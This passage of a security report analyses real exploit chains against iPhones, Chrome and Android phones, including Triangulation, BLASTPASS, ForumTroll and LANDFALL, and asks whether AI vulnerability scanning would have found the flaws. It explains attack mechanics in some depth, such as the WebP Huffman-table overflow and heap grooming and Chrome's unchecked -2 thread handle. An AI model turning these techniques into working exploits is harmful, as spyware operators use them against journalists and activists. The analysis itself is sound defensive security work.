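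Alternatively, the attackers may have learned about the feature from people or tools that used it for its intended purpose. Larin and colleagues guess that Apple's engineers or a factory used it for debugging or testing, or that it stayed in the chips by mistake. The error-correcting code is consistent with testing, since anyone who writes directly to a cache to test it must also supply the check bits. If such tests existed, documents or programs describing the registers probably did too, and someone could have stolen, copied or bought them. No evidence of this has become public. Kaspersky could not establish whether Apple had designed the feature or taken it from a supplier.

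Apple could also have revealed the registers by accident, in firmware or source code that it later cleaned up. Larin knew of a precedent from Sony's PlayStation, whose Blu-ray drives he had once broken into through similar registers. Early versions of the drives' firmware had used those registers openly, and the registers still worked after Sony's programmers stopped using them. He doubted that this had happened at Apple, because the graphics coprocessor was fairly new and he had found no sign that any public firmware had ever used the feature, but he couldn't rule out a single careless release.

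Several readers who commented on Kaspersky's report suspected that Apple had built in a backdoor on purpose. The secret formula had been one of the more suspicious details, and marcan's finding gives it an innocent explanation but doesn't settle what the feature was for. When Apple fixed the flaw, it disguised the names of the new entries in the kernel's list, so Larin could not use them to identify the second group of registers.

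### Who was behind it

Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed the US National Security Agency and said the attackers had also hacked diplomatic staff in Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023). Хакер's *Эксплоит-кит Coruna связан с «Операцией Триангуляция»* (2026) notes that the FSB and Russia's Federal Protective Service made the accusation jointly, shortly before Kaspersky published its own report. As a rival of the NSA, the FSB had reasons to make the accusation whether or not it could prove it. Kaspersky did not name a state in its first report or in its account of the full chain that December.

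The choice of victims is weak evidence that a state was behind the attacks. Kaspersky said it was confident that it had not been the main target (Sophos' *Apple patch fixes zero day kernel hole reported by Kaspersky update now*), but nobody has published a reliable list of the other victims. Press estimates ranged from dozens of infected phones to thousands. Kaspersky also concluded in 2026 that whoever wrote Triangulation's kernel exploits also wrote those in Coruna, a later exploit kit (IT-Online's *Kaspersky warns that Coruna is part of Operation Triangulation cyberespionage*, 2026). That is evidence about the developer, not about the customer who ordered the attacks.

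Uncertainty about who the attackers were also makes it harder to judge how they learned of the registers. An intelligence agency could have recruited an employee or intercepted documents, while a small company would have been more likely to experiment or buy the information.

### What more scanning would have found

One party has an advantage in skill if it finds more than another in the same material. It has an advantage in information if it has material the other lacks, such as a chip's design documents or test results. Many weaker AIs can narrow an advantage in skill by scanning the same code repeatedly and from different angles, but no amount of scanning will reveal a register that the code never mentions.

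Finding the first two zero-days required no special information, at least for Apple. The kernel flaw was an integer overflow, like the one NSO exploited in the JBIG2 decoder, and Apple publishes its kernel's source code. Outsiders had no documentation for the font instruction, and a fuzzer built from the public specification would not have been designed to test it. But Apple had the source code that implemented the instruction, so its own staff and tools could have examined that code. Larin and colleagues say too little about the Safari flaw to judge how hard it was to find.

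The hardware step is different, but the attackers did not necessarily know more than Apple. Daring Fireball's *‘Triangulation’* (2023) quotes Ars Technica's view that few people, if any, outside Apple and suppliers such as Arm knew of the feature. Someone on the defenders' side had designed it, but it is unclear whether the people who decided which addresses the kernel should block knew about it. If they didn't, the main problem was communication within Apple or between Apple and a supplier, and a complete list of the chip's registers would have helped more than a better scanner.

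marcan's work shows that skill can also produce information. Someone with an ordinary Mac can test how its chip reacts, and the results are facts that no amount of reading would have supplied. An AI with access to hardware could run such tests day and night, for either side. A slightly stronger AI that had only the source code would have been as blind to these registers as the weaker ones, so this part of the chain is poor evidence that a small lead in skill defeats broad scanning. It is better evidence that scanning can miss a flaw entirely when defenders give the scanner only part of the system.

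Scanning could still have broken the chain earlier. The attackers could use the registers only after exploiting a kernel overflow that let them reach the phone's physical memory, and ordinary searching might have found that overflow first. The attackers would then have needed another kernel flaw, but they could have kept the hardware step, which worked on five generations of iPhone chips, from the A12 to the A16. Knowledge of such a hardware feature stays useful to attackers until defenders learn of it. Defenders learned of this one because the attackers used it against a company that was monitoring its own network. Apple could have protected the registers without knowing about the attack, or even what the registers did, if its kernel had refused access to every hardware address that the system had no reason to use.

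## BLASTPASS (2023): the image flaw that years of fuzzing had missed

Scanning Apple's software could not have revealed the hardware registers behind Operation Triangulation, because the software contained no reference to them. BLASTPASS, a zero-click attack that NSO's customers used against iPhones in 2023, relied on a much more accessible flaw. It was in an open-source image library that Google had been fuzzing for years, in code that the fuzzers reached all the time.

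### A Wallet pass with mislabelled pictures

The Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes how the group found the attack while checking the iPhone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. The attack installed Pegasus and worked against iOS 16.6, then the latest version. It arrived by iMessage as a pass, the kind of file Apple's Wallet app uses for tickets and boarding cards.

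Ian Beer of Google Project Zero obtained several of these passes that November, along with crash logs from failed attempts. Each pass was an archive containing two images with names ending in ".png". One was really a WebP, a format Google introduced in 2010, and the other was a TIFF. NSO had used the same trick in 2021, when it labelled a PDF as a GIF.

Beer found that BlastDoor, Apple's sandbox for incoming messages, had opened the pass and its pictures, and that the exploit ran inside the sandbox. Outsiders had first assumed that the pass carried the pictures around BlastDoor, as the false GIF had done. Ben Hawkes, a former head of Project Zero, suggested this in Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* two weeks after Apple's patch. Crash logs that Beer received in late 2024 point to a second path outside BlastDoor, through the Messages app's own process, but those attacks took place in November 2023,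 two months after Apple had patched the flaw.

This time Apple had put the sandbox in the right place, but the code inside it still accepted files it should have rejected. When Beer opened a captured pass with the functions that ordinary apps use, they rejected it because it lacked several required files, but BlastDoor's supposedly secure preview code drew it anyway. Apple patched both the image decoder and Wallet, and Beer guesses that the Wallet patch dealt with passes whose pictures weren't really PNGs. If Apple had required real PNGs earlier, it would have blocked these passes without anyone knowing about the flaw in WebP. The Citizen Lab and Apple's security team both said that Lockdown Mode blocked the attack.

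### A table sized for valid codes

WebP has a lossless mode, which compresses a picture without changing any pixel. It uses Huffman coding, which gives common values short strings of bits and rare values longer ones. In a code for three values, the most common value might get 0 and the others 10 and 11. To save space, the file lists only the length of each string (here 1, 2 and 2), and the decoder works out the strings from those lengths.

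A code is complete if every possible sequence of bits means something. The lengths of a complete code satisfy a simple equation:

sum of 2^(−length) over all values = 1

The lengths 1, 2 and 2 give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The lengths 1, 2 and 3 give only 7/8, because no value uses the string 111, so that code is incomplete.

For speed, the decoder turns each code into a lookup table. It needs five such tables at a time, and WebP's programmers placed them one after another in a single block of memory. They calculated the block's size in advance with a tool by Mark Adler, one of the creators of the compression library zlib. The tool finds the largest table that any complete code can require. The result holds only for complete codes, as stated in the tool's documentation. For the last and smallest table, which covers 40 values, the maximum is 410 entries. Hawkes checked every valid code of that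 size and found none that needed more, which confirmed the programmers' arithmetic.

Their mistake was to have the decoder write each code's table before checking that the code was complete. An incomplete code could make it write entries at positions that no complete code would reach. Usually this did no harm, because the block had room to spare. But if the first four codes were valid and produced the largest possible tables, a particular kind of incomplete code in fifth place made the decoder write past the end of the block. The decoder then detected the bad code and stopped, but it had already corrupted memory.

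### From one stray value to control

The flaw was awkward to exploit because it let the attackers write only one value, which they could barely choose, at a fixed distance past the block, and the decoder then stopped reading the picture. Beer found that the image data took up about one kilobyte and did nothing except trigger the flaw. He had expected another computer built out of image features, like the one in FORCEDENTRY, where the JBIG2 decoder kept processing NSO's drawing commands after the overflow.

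The rest of the 5.5-megabyte file was metadata in a field meant for the camera manufacturer's notes. Unpacking it caused nearly half a million memory requests, which the attackers had designed to place the block of tables directly in front of the phone's records of which memory was in use. The stray value changed one record, making a small piece of memory look much larger than it was. When decoding failed and the decoder released that piece, the phone also marked as free neighbouring memory that still held live data.

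The phone draws the pictures in a pass one after another, so the second picture, a TIFF, could take over the wrongly freed memory and overwrite part of an address stored there. The altered address led to an object that the attackers had forged, and when the phone tried to dispose of the object, it ran functions of their choice. A WebP sent alone would have caused the same damage, but nothing would have followed to exploit it.

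Two mitigations should have blocked the attack. Address randomisation failed because the attackers already knew the target phone's memory layout when they built the pass. Beer thinks they obtained it with a separate exploit against HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, but he could not recover that exploit. The Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) had described an NSO attack from October 2022 that also worked in two steps against different processes, and Beer suspects it used the same leak or a similar one. He recommends giving BlastDoor its own random layout, so that addresses learned from another process would be useless there.

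Pointer authentication failed for a different reason. Many objects hold only a pointer to a table of signed function addresses, and Apple had not signed that pointer. The attackers replaced it with pointers to other genuine tables, whose signatures were all valid.

Beer calls the arrangement of memory "impressively complicated and precise" but considers the techniques well known. NSO seems to have used some of them since 2022. The final stage probably contained an escape from BlastDoor, but the attackers had encrypted it and sent the key in a later message, which the analysts never found. If NSO could reuse its methods, the scarce part of the attack was the flaw in the decoder. Apple's patch fixed that flaw but left the problem with unsigned pointers, which Beer expects to be harder to fix.

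### Why the fuzzers did not reach it

The WebP library decodes a binary file format and is written in C, which makes it close to an ideal subject for fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for years. Hawkes examined the public coverage data and found that the fuzzers had tested the lossless mode extensively, whereas in GStreamer they had run only about a fifth of the code.

Most modern fuzzers use coverage as a guide. They change a file at random, run the program on it, and keep the file for further changes if it made the program execute code that no earlier file had reached. This breaks a hard search into easy steps. Suppose that triggering a flaw takes five unusual conditions, and that a random change has one chance in 10,000 of producing each. If each condition leads to new code, the fuzzer can save its progress after every step and needs about 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 attempts. If none does,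 it has to produce all five at once, which takes about 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ attempts. At a million files per second, the first search takes about 0.05 seconds and the other about three million years.

The WebP flaw was much closer to the second kind. Building the largest possible table runs the same instructions as building an ordinary one, so a file that does this looks no more promising than any other. Most random changes also make a valid code invalid, and the decoder then rejects the file. Nobody has calculated the real odds, but Hawkes describes the input as one among billions of possibilities, where a single wrong bit at any stage means nothing happens.

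Even full coverage does not rule out a flaw like this one, because coverage figures record only which lines of a program have run, not the values those lines handled. The lines that build the tables must have run an enormous number of times, always with tables that fitted.

After the attack, Google released a new fuzzer aimed at WebP's Huffman code. Hawkes adapted it to the vulnerable version and ran it for a while, but it did not find the flaw. A short run by one person is weak evidence, but he had predicted the result. He thought an ordinary fuzzer would have needed a starting file already very close to one that triggers the flaw. He was less sure about symbolic execution, a method that treats the input as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a chosen point in the program.

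He compares the case with a flaw in FreeType, a font library, that attackers had also exploited before its developers knew of it. FreeType had been heavily fuzzed too, but the small program that fed it test data did not call the library the way real software does. Correcting that program would have let the fuzzers find the flaw. No such correction was available for WebP, and running the same kind of fuzzer on more machines would have added almost nothing, because copies of one fuzzer all miss the same flaws. Many weak searchers can make up for their weakness only if they search in different ways.

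### Finding it by reading

Hawkes suspects that whoever found the flaw did so by reading the source code. A reader would see that the decoder reserves a block of memory and writes to it without checking for the end, and would want to know why that was supposed to be safe. Answering that question requires working through the mathematics of Huffman tables in detail, and he doubts that many auditors would have kept going long enough to do it.

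Building a file that triggered the flaw took him about three full working days, even though he knew from the patch which function was at fault and had help from a researcher who goes by mistymntncop. He adjusted the code lengths by hand, then generated them at random from distributions that favoured large tables, but neither method got past the limit. He next looked for a valid code that needed more room than the tool had predicted, convinced himself that none existed, and only then tried an invalid code in the last position.

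Proving that the flaw existed was therefore much harder than suspecting it. *Researching BLASTPASS* notes that the decoder for the compression format Brotli builds tables in a similar way but checks the shape of the code first, so it was never vulnerable. Someone who read both decoders could have suggested the same order for WebP without producing a malicious file. The actual patch has a similar effect, because the decoder now goes through the construction once without writing anything and rejects bad codes at that stage. Hawkes found that the patch prevents the overflow through this rejection, and not, as he had first thought, by reserving more memory when a table needs it.

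Whoever found the flaw for NSO's exploit saw something that Google's defences had missed, which supports the idea that a more capable searcher can exploit flaws that weaker ones miss. But the searchers that failed here were fuzzers, which don't read code. Finding the flaw mainly required reading the code, questioning an assumption and being patient, and patience is easy for a machine. AI systems have since found other flaws in programs that had been fuzzed for years. A mediocre AI reviewer would probably have flagged the late check, though it might also have flagged many harmless things, and a maintainer would still have had to act on the report. Hawkes similarly called in 2023 for more source code review and less reliance on fuzzing for complex parsers.

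### One library in many products

The flaw affected Chrome, Android and much other software as well as Apple's products, because they also include the WebP library. Apple reported it to the WebP project on 6 September 2023, and Tenable, a security company, notes that the Citizen Lab informed Google the same day. On 7 September Apple released a fix for iPhones, and the WebP developers published theirs in the library's public source code. Chrome users did not receive the WebP fix until 12 September. For five days, anyone who followed the library's changes could study the fix while Chrome was still vulnerable.

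Other companies had more trouble learning that they were affected, because Apple and Google had registered the same flaw under different numbers and Google had listed it as a flaw in Chrome. Google later added the library itself to its entry, according to Tenable. When Hawkes wrote on 21 September, Google had added the fix to Android's source code but had not yet sent it to phones, and he expected it in the October update. Until then, he warned, attackers might be able to exploit the flaw remotely through apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. He also criticised the vendors for publishing so little, because he thought attackers have the time and motive to work out the details from a patch, while few defenders do.

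Hawkes thought the code was still very hard to reason about and that nobody should count on fuzzers to find any remaining flaws. Three years later, XBOW's chain against Chrome used a flaw in the decoder for animated WebP images.

### Zero-click attacks since then

Paragon, another spyware vendor, could also still get into an iPhone without a click. In early 2025 someone used its spyware, Graphite, against the iPhones of at least two journalists in Europe. The Citizen Lab confirmed both cases with high confidence, according to BeyondMachines' *Paragon's Graphite Spyware targets European journalists through iPhone flaws*. One target was the Italian reporter Ciro Pellegrino, and the other chose to remain anonymous.

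NSO's customers also continued their attacks. In August 2023, a few weeks before the discovery of BLASTPASS, attackers tried to break into the phones of two members of civil society in Serbia. The Citizen Lab's *Spyware Targeting Against Serbian Civil Society* (2023) found that both attempts went through HomeKit and came within about a minute of each other, but the lab could not identify the spyware at the time. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) attributes both to Pegasus.

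Three years later, a member of Serbia's student protest movement received a warning from Apple and had their iPhone examined. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) concludes that a zero-click iMessage exploit installed Pegasus on it between December 2025 and January 2026. The Citizen Lab believes Apple has patched the flaw "as of iOS 18.4.1". But The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) points out that Apple released that version in April 2025. The infection came about eight months later.

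If the version number is right, the student's phone had probably gone without updates for most of a year, and NSO's customer got in with an n-day. The case would then be evidence of how slowly people update their phones, not of NSO's ability to find new flaws. However, the Citizen Lab also writes that Apple patched the flaw "subsequently", which suggests the fix came after the attack, and refers to a patch in "recent iOS versions", though iOS 18.4.1 was 17 months old by September 2026. The number may be a mistake, in which case NSO could have had a working zero-day against iMessage at the end of 2025. Bill Marczak of the Citizen Lab told Starks (2026), in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, that Apple's updates had broken the exploit, but he didn't say which update. Knowing which iOS version the phone was running would largely settle the matter, but the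 Citizen Lab has not said.

A second Serbian case became public in October 2026. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that someone hacked the iPhone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, with Pegasus during 2026. The attack was again a zero-click, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Spyware Infection Confirmed on Serbian University Rector's iPhone Days Before Election* (2026), but the Citizen Lab has not said when in the year it happened. Without the date and the phone's software version, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether NSO had found a way into a fully updated iPhone or was still using an old exploit.

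## Chrome and Android (2023–2025): attacks through the less protected code nearby

The WebP flaw that NSO used against iPhones was also in Chrome, but an attacker who exploited it there would still have needed a way out of the sandbox. In 2025 Google's analysts studied several sandbox escapes, each of which depended on the particular operating system or graphics hardware Chrome was running on.

### Fewer flaws in the browser itself

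Chrome's privileged browser process acts on requests from the renderers, supervises them and runs the user interface. A separate process passes drawing commands to the graphics chip.

Charrier and colleagues report that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 90 exploited zero-days that Google tracked in 2025, or at most eight. The share was much higher in 2021 and 2022. The researchers see the drop as a sign that browser hardening works, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count on its own.

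The counting method may also exaggerate the drop. It appears to assign each flaw to the product that contains it, so if an attack starts in Chrome and continues through a Qualcomm driver, only the first flaw counts toward Chrome's total. Zero-days in mobile operating systems rose from 9 to 15 in the same year, partly because several chains used three or more flaws. Attackers could therefore have reached as many people through Chrome as before while using fewer flaws in Chrome itself.

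Charrier and colleagues examined five sandbox escapes from 2025. None was generic to the browser sandbox, though some from 2021 and 2023 had been. One worked only on Windows, and one went through the Android Runtime, the system that runs Android apps. Two used graphics libraries for Qualcomm's Adreno and Arm's Mali chips, and the last used Apple's graphics software. This is progress for Chrome. An escape through a Qualcomm library doesn't work on a phone with a Mali chip, so an attacker with varied targets now needs several escapes where one might have been enough before.

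### The number Chrome did not check

Kaspersky discovered the Windows escape after detecting a wave of infections in Russia in mid-March 2025. Journalists, academics, officials and employees of financial institutions had received emails inviting them to the Primakov Readings, a real forum on international affairs. Each email contained a personalised link that worked only briefly. Opening the link in Chrome infected the computer without any further action.

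The web page first ran a script that made the browser do a calculation through its graphics interface. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* suggests this was meant to confirm that a real browser had opened the link, not a mail server checking it for malware. The next step should have been an exploit that took over the renderer, but Kaspersky never obtained it. *Operation ForumTroll*, the company's first report on the attack, explains that capturing it would have meant waiting for more attacks while users remained at risk. The analysts did capture the sandbox escape, which exploited a flaw now listed as CVE-2025-2783.

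Windows programs use numbers called handles to refer to files, processes and threads (the separate strands of work within a process). A renderer isn't allowed to pass a handle directly to another process, so it asks Chrome's browser process to copy the handle over. Windows also has special numbers that look like handles, such as −1 for "the current process" and −2 for "the current thread". What they refer to depends on which program uses them.

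The attackers' renderer sent the browser process a request to copy the handle −2. Windows interprets −2 as a thread of whichever process uses it. Because the browser process made the copy, Windows produced a real handle to one of the browser process's own threads, which the browser process then passed to the renderer. The attackers now controlled a thread outside the sandbox and could make it run their code.

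Chrome's code already checked for −1 but not for −2. Kaspersky's analysts wrote that the exploit bypassed the sandbox "as if it didn't even exist" without doing anything obviously forbidden. The flaw was a logic error, like the ones NSO used to escape the iPhone's sandbox in 2021.

Charrier and colleagues count this as an escape through the operating system, but the missing check was in Chrome's code. Its programmers had overlooked a quirk of Windows that Microsoft documents publicly. A fairly weak AI that noticed the check for −1 and asked which other numbers Windows treats specially could plausibly have found the flaw, though that question is easier to ask with hindsight. Firefox's developers had made a similar mistake and found it only after Google fixed Chrome's.

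Google's fix, released on 25 March, blocked the whole chain even though no defender had seen the first exploit. The attackers may have kept that exploit and needed only a new escape to use it again.

Kaspersky at first attributed the attack to a state-sponsored group. By October it had also linked the tools to the Italian spyware maker Memento Labs. Memento is the successor to Hacking Team, one of the oldest spyware vendors, which lost more than 400 gigabytes of internal data to a hacker in 2015. Kaspersky found Memento's new spyware, Dante, in other attacks by the same group, and it shared code with the Chrome exploit. Kaspersky did not see Dante in the March attacks, so the link is based mainly on the shared code and similar working methods.

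### Out through the graphics driver

Web pages can use the graphics chip to draw three-dimensional scenes, so they can send commands to code that Google didn't write. On Android, the commands go from the renderer to Chrome's graphics process. There they pass through ANGLE, which the UAE Cyber Security Council describes as the layer Chrome uses to render graphics content, and then reach a library specific to the phone's graphics chip. That library relies on a driver in the kernel.

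Charrier and colleagues describe a chain of three exploits that attackers used against phones with Mali graphics. The first took over the renderer. The second sent the graphics process drawing commands that were each valid but should not have come in that order. One command started an operation that used a buffer, an area of memory for temporary data, and the next set up the buffer again before the operation had finished. The Mali library then wrote outside the memory it was supposed to use, which let the attackers take over the graphics process. The third gained control of the phone through a flaw in the kernel's code for timing processes.

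Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks state hackers and spyware vendors, reported the graphics flaw on 23 June 2025 (Paganini, 2025, *CVE-2025-6554 marks the fifth actively exploited Chrome Zero-Day patched by Google*). By 16 July, Google had released a fix that made ANGLE reject the faulty sequence, so a Chrome update could protect users even if their phone's maker had not yet updated the Mali library. ANGLE could have rejected the sequence earlier if someone had compared what it allowed with what the library could handle safely.

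The Qualcomm chain had the same three-part structure. Its graphics flaw has a register number from 2025, its renderer flaw one from 2024, and its kernel flaw one from 2023. Either the attackers aimed the chain at phones that were missing old patches, or they had been using the graphics flaw for a year or more before anyone caught it. Charrier and colleagues don't say which.

The escape through the Android Runtime did not use graphics code. From a compromised renderer, the attackers sent Android a notification containing a malformed object, which a highly privileged system process unpacked, running their code. Google's analysts had seen attackers use this route out of Chrome before, with flaws that Android's makers had already patched, so the route stayed useful after individual flaws were fixed.

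Kernel drivers, which attackers often use for the last step, have been a persistent weakness. Google Project Zero (2026) calls them a "soft target" and notes that Google's analysts have reported 16 Android driver flaws in use by attackers since 2023. Chip companies such as Qualcomm and Arm have tried to make their drivers safer, but attackers have found new flaws faster.

### Intellexa's supply of exploits

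Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, accounts for a large part of the attacks on Chrome and Android that Google has caught. It consists of several legal entities in Greece, Ireland, Hungary, North Macedonia and elsewhere. US sanctions had not stopped it by 3 December 2025, when Google published an account of the company's exploits and warned that Predator had allegedly targeted "several hundred accounts" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator*, 2025).

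Google attributes 15 of about 70 zero-days since 2021 to Intellexa, or roughly one in five. The 70 are only those documented by Google's own threat analysts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*, so the total is lower than the number of zero-days known worldwide in 2025 alone. Intellexa's share may partly reflect how closely Google watches this vendor.

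The list includes both old and new kinds of sandbox escape. A table that Red Hot Cyber reproduces from Google's account includes a 2021 flaw in Portals, a Chrome feature for embedding pages. Charrier and colleagues cite this flaw as an example of a generic escape. Gurucul's *Sanctioned but still spying* (2025) links Intellexa to the 2025 escape through the Android Runtime. But the table also includes a 2021 Android flaw that attackers used both to escape the sandbox and to gain higher privileges. Attackers already knew how to escape Chrome through the operating system, and by 2025 this was apparently the only way that still worked for those Google caught.

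Intellexa still needed a way into the renderer, and it repeatedly got in through V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company has a custom framework for exploiting V8 and has used it with five flaws, one registered in 2021, three in 2023 and one in 2025. Google observed an attack using the newest flaw in Saudi Arabia in June 2025. When Google patched one flaw, Intellexa could use the same framework with another.

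Google fuzzes Chrome and pays bounties for flaws in it, so V8 is hardly neglected. Weak code nearby therefore explains how attackers got out of the sandbox much better than how they got in. Keeping Intellexa out would require removing V8 flaws faster than it could obtain new ones, which nobody did for four years.

Charrier and colleagues call Intellexa a "prolific procurer and user" of zero-days, and Gurucul writes that it develops or acquires them. The published accounts don't say how many of the 15 it bought. If it bought most of them, we can infer little from its record about the skill of its own researchers. A vendor that buys exploits can choose the best finds of many independent researchers, so the attackers' side may also consist of many searchers, each of whom has to succeed only occasionally.

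Exploits can also remain useful as n-days, after patches are available. Google reported in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) that a suspected Russian state group had used the same exploits as Intellexa and NSO on visitors to Mongolian government websites. The exploits included a chain against Chrome on Android.

### One flaw in Samsung's image library

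Some attackers achieved their goals on Android phones without going through Chrome or taking over the kernel. In mid-2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was looking for samples of a new iPhone attack when it found malicious images aimed at Samsung phones. Someone had uploaded them between July 2024 and February 2025 to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malware. The images contained previously unknown spyware, which Unit 42 named LANDFALL.

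The images were in DNG, a format for unprocessed camera data, and their file names suggested that the attackers had sent them over WhatsApp. The images exploited a flaw in Quram, an image library found only on Samsung devices (CVE-2025-21042). WhatsApp saves downloaded pictures in the phone's shared media store. A Samsung service that provides AI features to other apps regularly scans this store and uses Quram to decode what it finds.

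The service decoded the pictures in its own process, with no sandbox around the decoder. Chrome's developers follow a "rule of two", under which a program may combine at most two of untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privilege. Samsung's service combined all three. Attackers who took over the decoder could immediately read everything the service could, including all the photos and videos in the shared store.

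Charrier and colleagues describe the flaw as powerful and "quite shallow". It let the attackers write data of their choice at positions they controlled. Samsung had not compiled pointer authentication into the library, and the structure of DNG files made it easy to arrange memory predictably. Address randomisation was the only serious obstacle left, and the attackers had to work around it. Researchers found several more flaws in the same library over the following months, so a broad search would probably have been productive.

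The image flaw alone may not have been enough for everything LANDFALL was built to do. The spyware was designed to record from the microphone, track the phone's location and copy contacts, and it included a component to loosen Android's security rules. Unit 42 suspects that the full chain included other exploits but has not found any. The image flaw would have been enough for an attacker who wanted only the victim's photos and videos.

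Unit 42 considers it possible that the attack was zero-click, but Google's analysts found no evidence of this. WhatsApp is designed not to download pictures automatically from contacts the user doesn't trust, so a victim would normally have had to tap the picture first. The Samsung service would then have decoded the file without further action from the victim. A zero-click attack would have had to bypass WhatsApp's restriction, and Unit 42 found no unknown flaw in WhatsApp that could have allowed this.

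The two groups also disagree about whether this was a zero-day. Unit 42 writes that attackers exploited the flaw before Samsung patched it, but Google has not confirmed this. The files are older than the patch, but their upload does not prove that an attack succeeded. Uploads came from Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco, which Unit 42 takes as a hint of where the targets were.

Someone privately reported the flaw to Samsung on 25 September 2024, and Samsung released a patch in April 2025. The newest file that Unit 42 found dates from 10 February 2025, more than four months after the report. By then Samsung also knew about the flaw, so the attackers didn't need to be better than defenders at finding flaws.

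### The WhatsApp attack on iPhones

The attack that Unit 42 had been looking for did work without a tap. In August 2025 Apple patched a flaw in how its devices decode DNG images (CVE-2025-43300), and WhatsApp disclosed that attackers had combined it with a flaw in its own app for iPhones and Macs (CVE-2025-55177). The WhatsApp flaw let the attackers make a device process content from a web address of their choice, so they could deliver a malicious image that the device would decode automatically.

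Apart from the make of phone, the main known difference between the two attacks is how the picture reached the phone. In the Samsung attack, as far as anyone has shown, the victim had to download it. In the iPhone attack, a flaw in WhatsApp delivered it, so the attackers needed one more flaw but the victim didn't have to do anything. According to The Hacker News (2025), the campaign may have targeted fewer than 200 people. Public accounts of the iPhone attack mention only two flaws, although full control of an iPhone would normally take more.

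Unit 42 could not tell whether the same group was behind both attacks. In August WhatsApp reported a second DNG flaw in Quram to Samsung, which patched it in September. Within about a year, attackers or researchers had found serious flaws in two companies' separate decoders for the same image format. Few people send unprocessed camera files to someone they don't know, so messaging apps could have avoided this exposure by refusing DNG files from strangers. Groß had recommended much the same for obscure image formats in 2020.

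### What it took Project Zero to break into a Pixel

The attackers in these cases never disclosed how much work their exploits took. The best published figures come from Project Zero's attack on the Pixel 9, which used a flaw in the phone's Dolby audio decoder and another in its BigWave driver. Google Project Zero (2026) built the chain because phone makers and other researchers had questioned whether such flaws were exploitable. Some also doubted that anyone except the best-funded attackers could still carry out a zero-click attack on Android.

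Project Zero then tried the same thing on the Pixel 10, which has no BigWave driver but has a new driver for its video chip. The table shows the effort the researchers reported for each flaw and how long Pixel owners waited for a patch.

| | Dolby decoder | BigWave driver | Pixel 10 video driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | about 3 weeks | about 4 weeks | none reported |
| Finding the flaw | under 2 days | under 1 day | 2 hours |
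| Writing the exploit | 8 person-weeks | 3 weeks for a basic version | under 1 day |
| From report to patch | 193 days | 200 days | 71 days |

The Pixel 9 chain took Project Zero about 18 weeks of work, and most of the preparation went into tools the team can reuse. That total excludes time spent reviewing other audio decoders, which had mixed results, and Project Zero's staff are unusually experienced. Even so, 18 weeks is far less than the two to three person-years that XBOW's estimate implies for a full Chrome chain before language models. Project Zero concluded that a well-resourced attacker could find the necessary flaws in a matter of person-weeks.

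The Dolby flaw was an integer overflow, like the one NSO exploited in the JBIG2 decoder. Dolby's decoder read the length of a block of data from the file, added a small amount and rounded the result up to a multiple of eight. Its programmers checked the addition for overflow but not the rounding. A few enormous lengths made the rounding overflow, and the decoder then reserved far too little memory. Dolby's public specification sets no upper limit on this length, which would make an experienced reader suspicious before looking at any code.

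As far as Project Zero knows, Google's fuzzing of Pixel software did not cover this decoder, though fuzzing probably wouldn't have found the flaw anyway. Dolby supplies the decoder to most phone makers without its source code, so outsiders have to work from the machine code. Ordinary users have little reason to send files in Dolby's formats, which Android phones can't record in and which mostly appear in films and television. Yet the phones automatically decoded such files from strangers. Google could have put the decoder out of reach of zero-click attacks with almost no loss to users.

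Two mitigations that should have slowed the researchers were not working. Android normally restricts which system calls a media decoder may make, but this filter was missing on the Pixel 9. The filter would have added at least a person-month to the work on the Dolby exploit. Kernel address randomisation was ineffective on Pixels because of a problem known since 2016, which Android and Linux developers had chosen not to prioritise. Project Zero estimates that working randomisation would have added about six weeks to the BigWave exploit and might have led the team to abandon it.

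The exploit also had to guess one detail of the decoder's memory layout, with a 1 in 16 chance of being right. A wrong guess crashed the decoder, which restarted after about three seconds, so an attacker could keep sending messages until one worked. Apple had introduced its growing restart delays in iOS 14 to prevent such repeated attempts.

Apple's devices contain the same Dolby decoder, but Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on them. Apple compiled the decoder with an option that adds memory bounds checks, and one of those checks stops the faulty write, so Apple did not need to find the flaw to protect iPhones from it. Apple's newer Memory Integrity Enforcement would not have helped, because the decoder divides up one large block of memory itself, and the hardware tags don't separate the pieces. Memory Integrity Enforcement could, however, have made a kernel flaw like the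 one in BigWave harder to exploit. Pixels have had the hardware for memory tagging since the Pixel 8, but Google leaves it off by default.

The flaws were fixed slowly even after they were found. Android rated both as moderate at first because each seemed limited on its own. The Dolby flaw gave an attacker control of only a restricted process, and the BigWave flaw could be reached only from such a process. Together they let a stranger take control of the phone. Dolby's advisory also played down the danger, although Project Zero had told the company that the flaw was highly exploitable. Samsung rated the Dolby flaw as critical and patched it in November 2025. Pixel owners got the patch 82 days after the details became public.

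Android now rates flaws like the Dolby one as critical. It rated the flaw in the Pixel 10's video driver as high severity from the start. Project Zero notes that the patch for that flaw was the first Android had released within 90 days for a driver flaw reported by this researcher.

Finding the video driver flaw took very little skill. The driver lets a program access the video chip's registers through its own memory, but its developers forgot to limit how much memory the program could ask for. By requesting a larger area, a program could read and change the kernel, which on Pixels always sits at the same physical address. Comments in the code suggest that the same developers had written the BigWave driver. Project Zero had hoped that its BigWave report would lead them to check their other drivers, but five months later its researchers found this flaw almost as soon as they looked. A weak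 AI could probably have found it too, if anyone had used one to review the driver.

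## Coruna and DarkSword (2025–2026): how elite chains reached ordinary attackers

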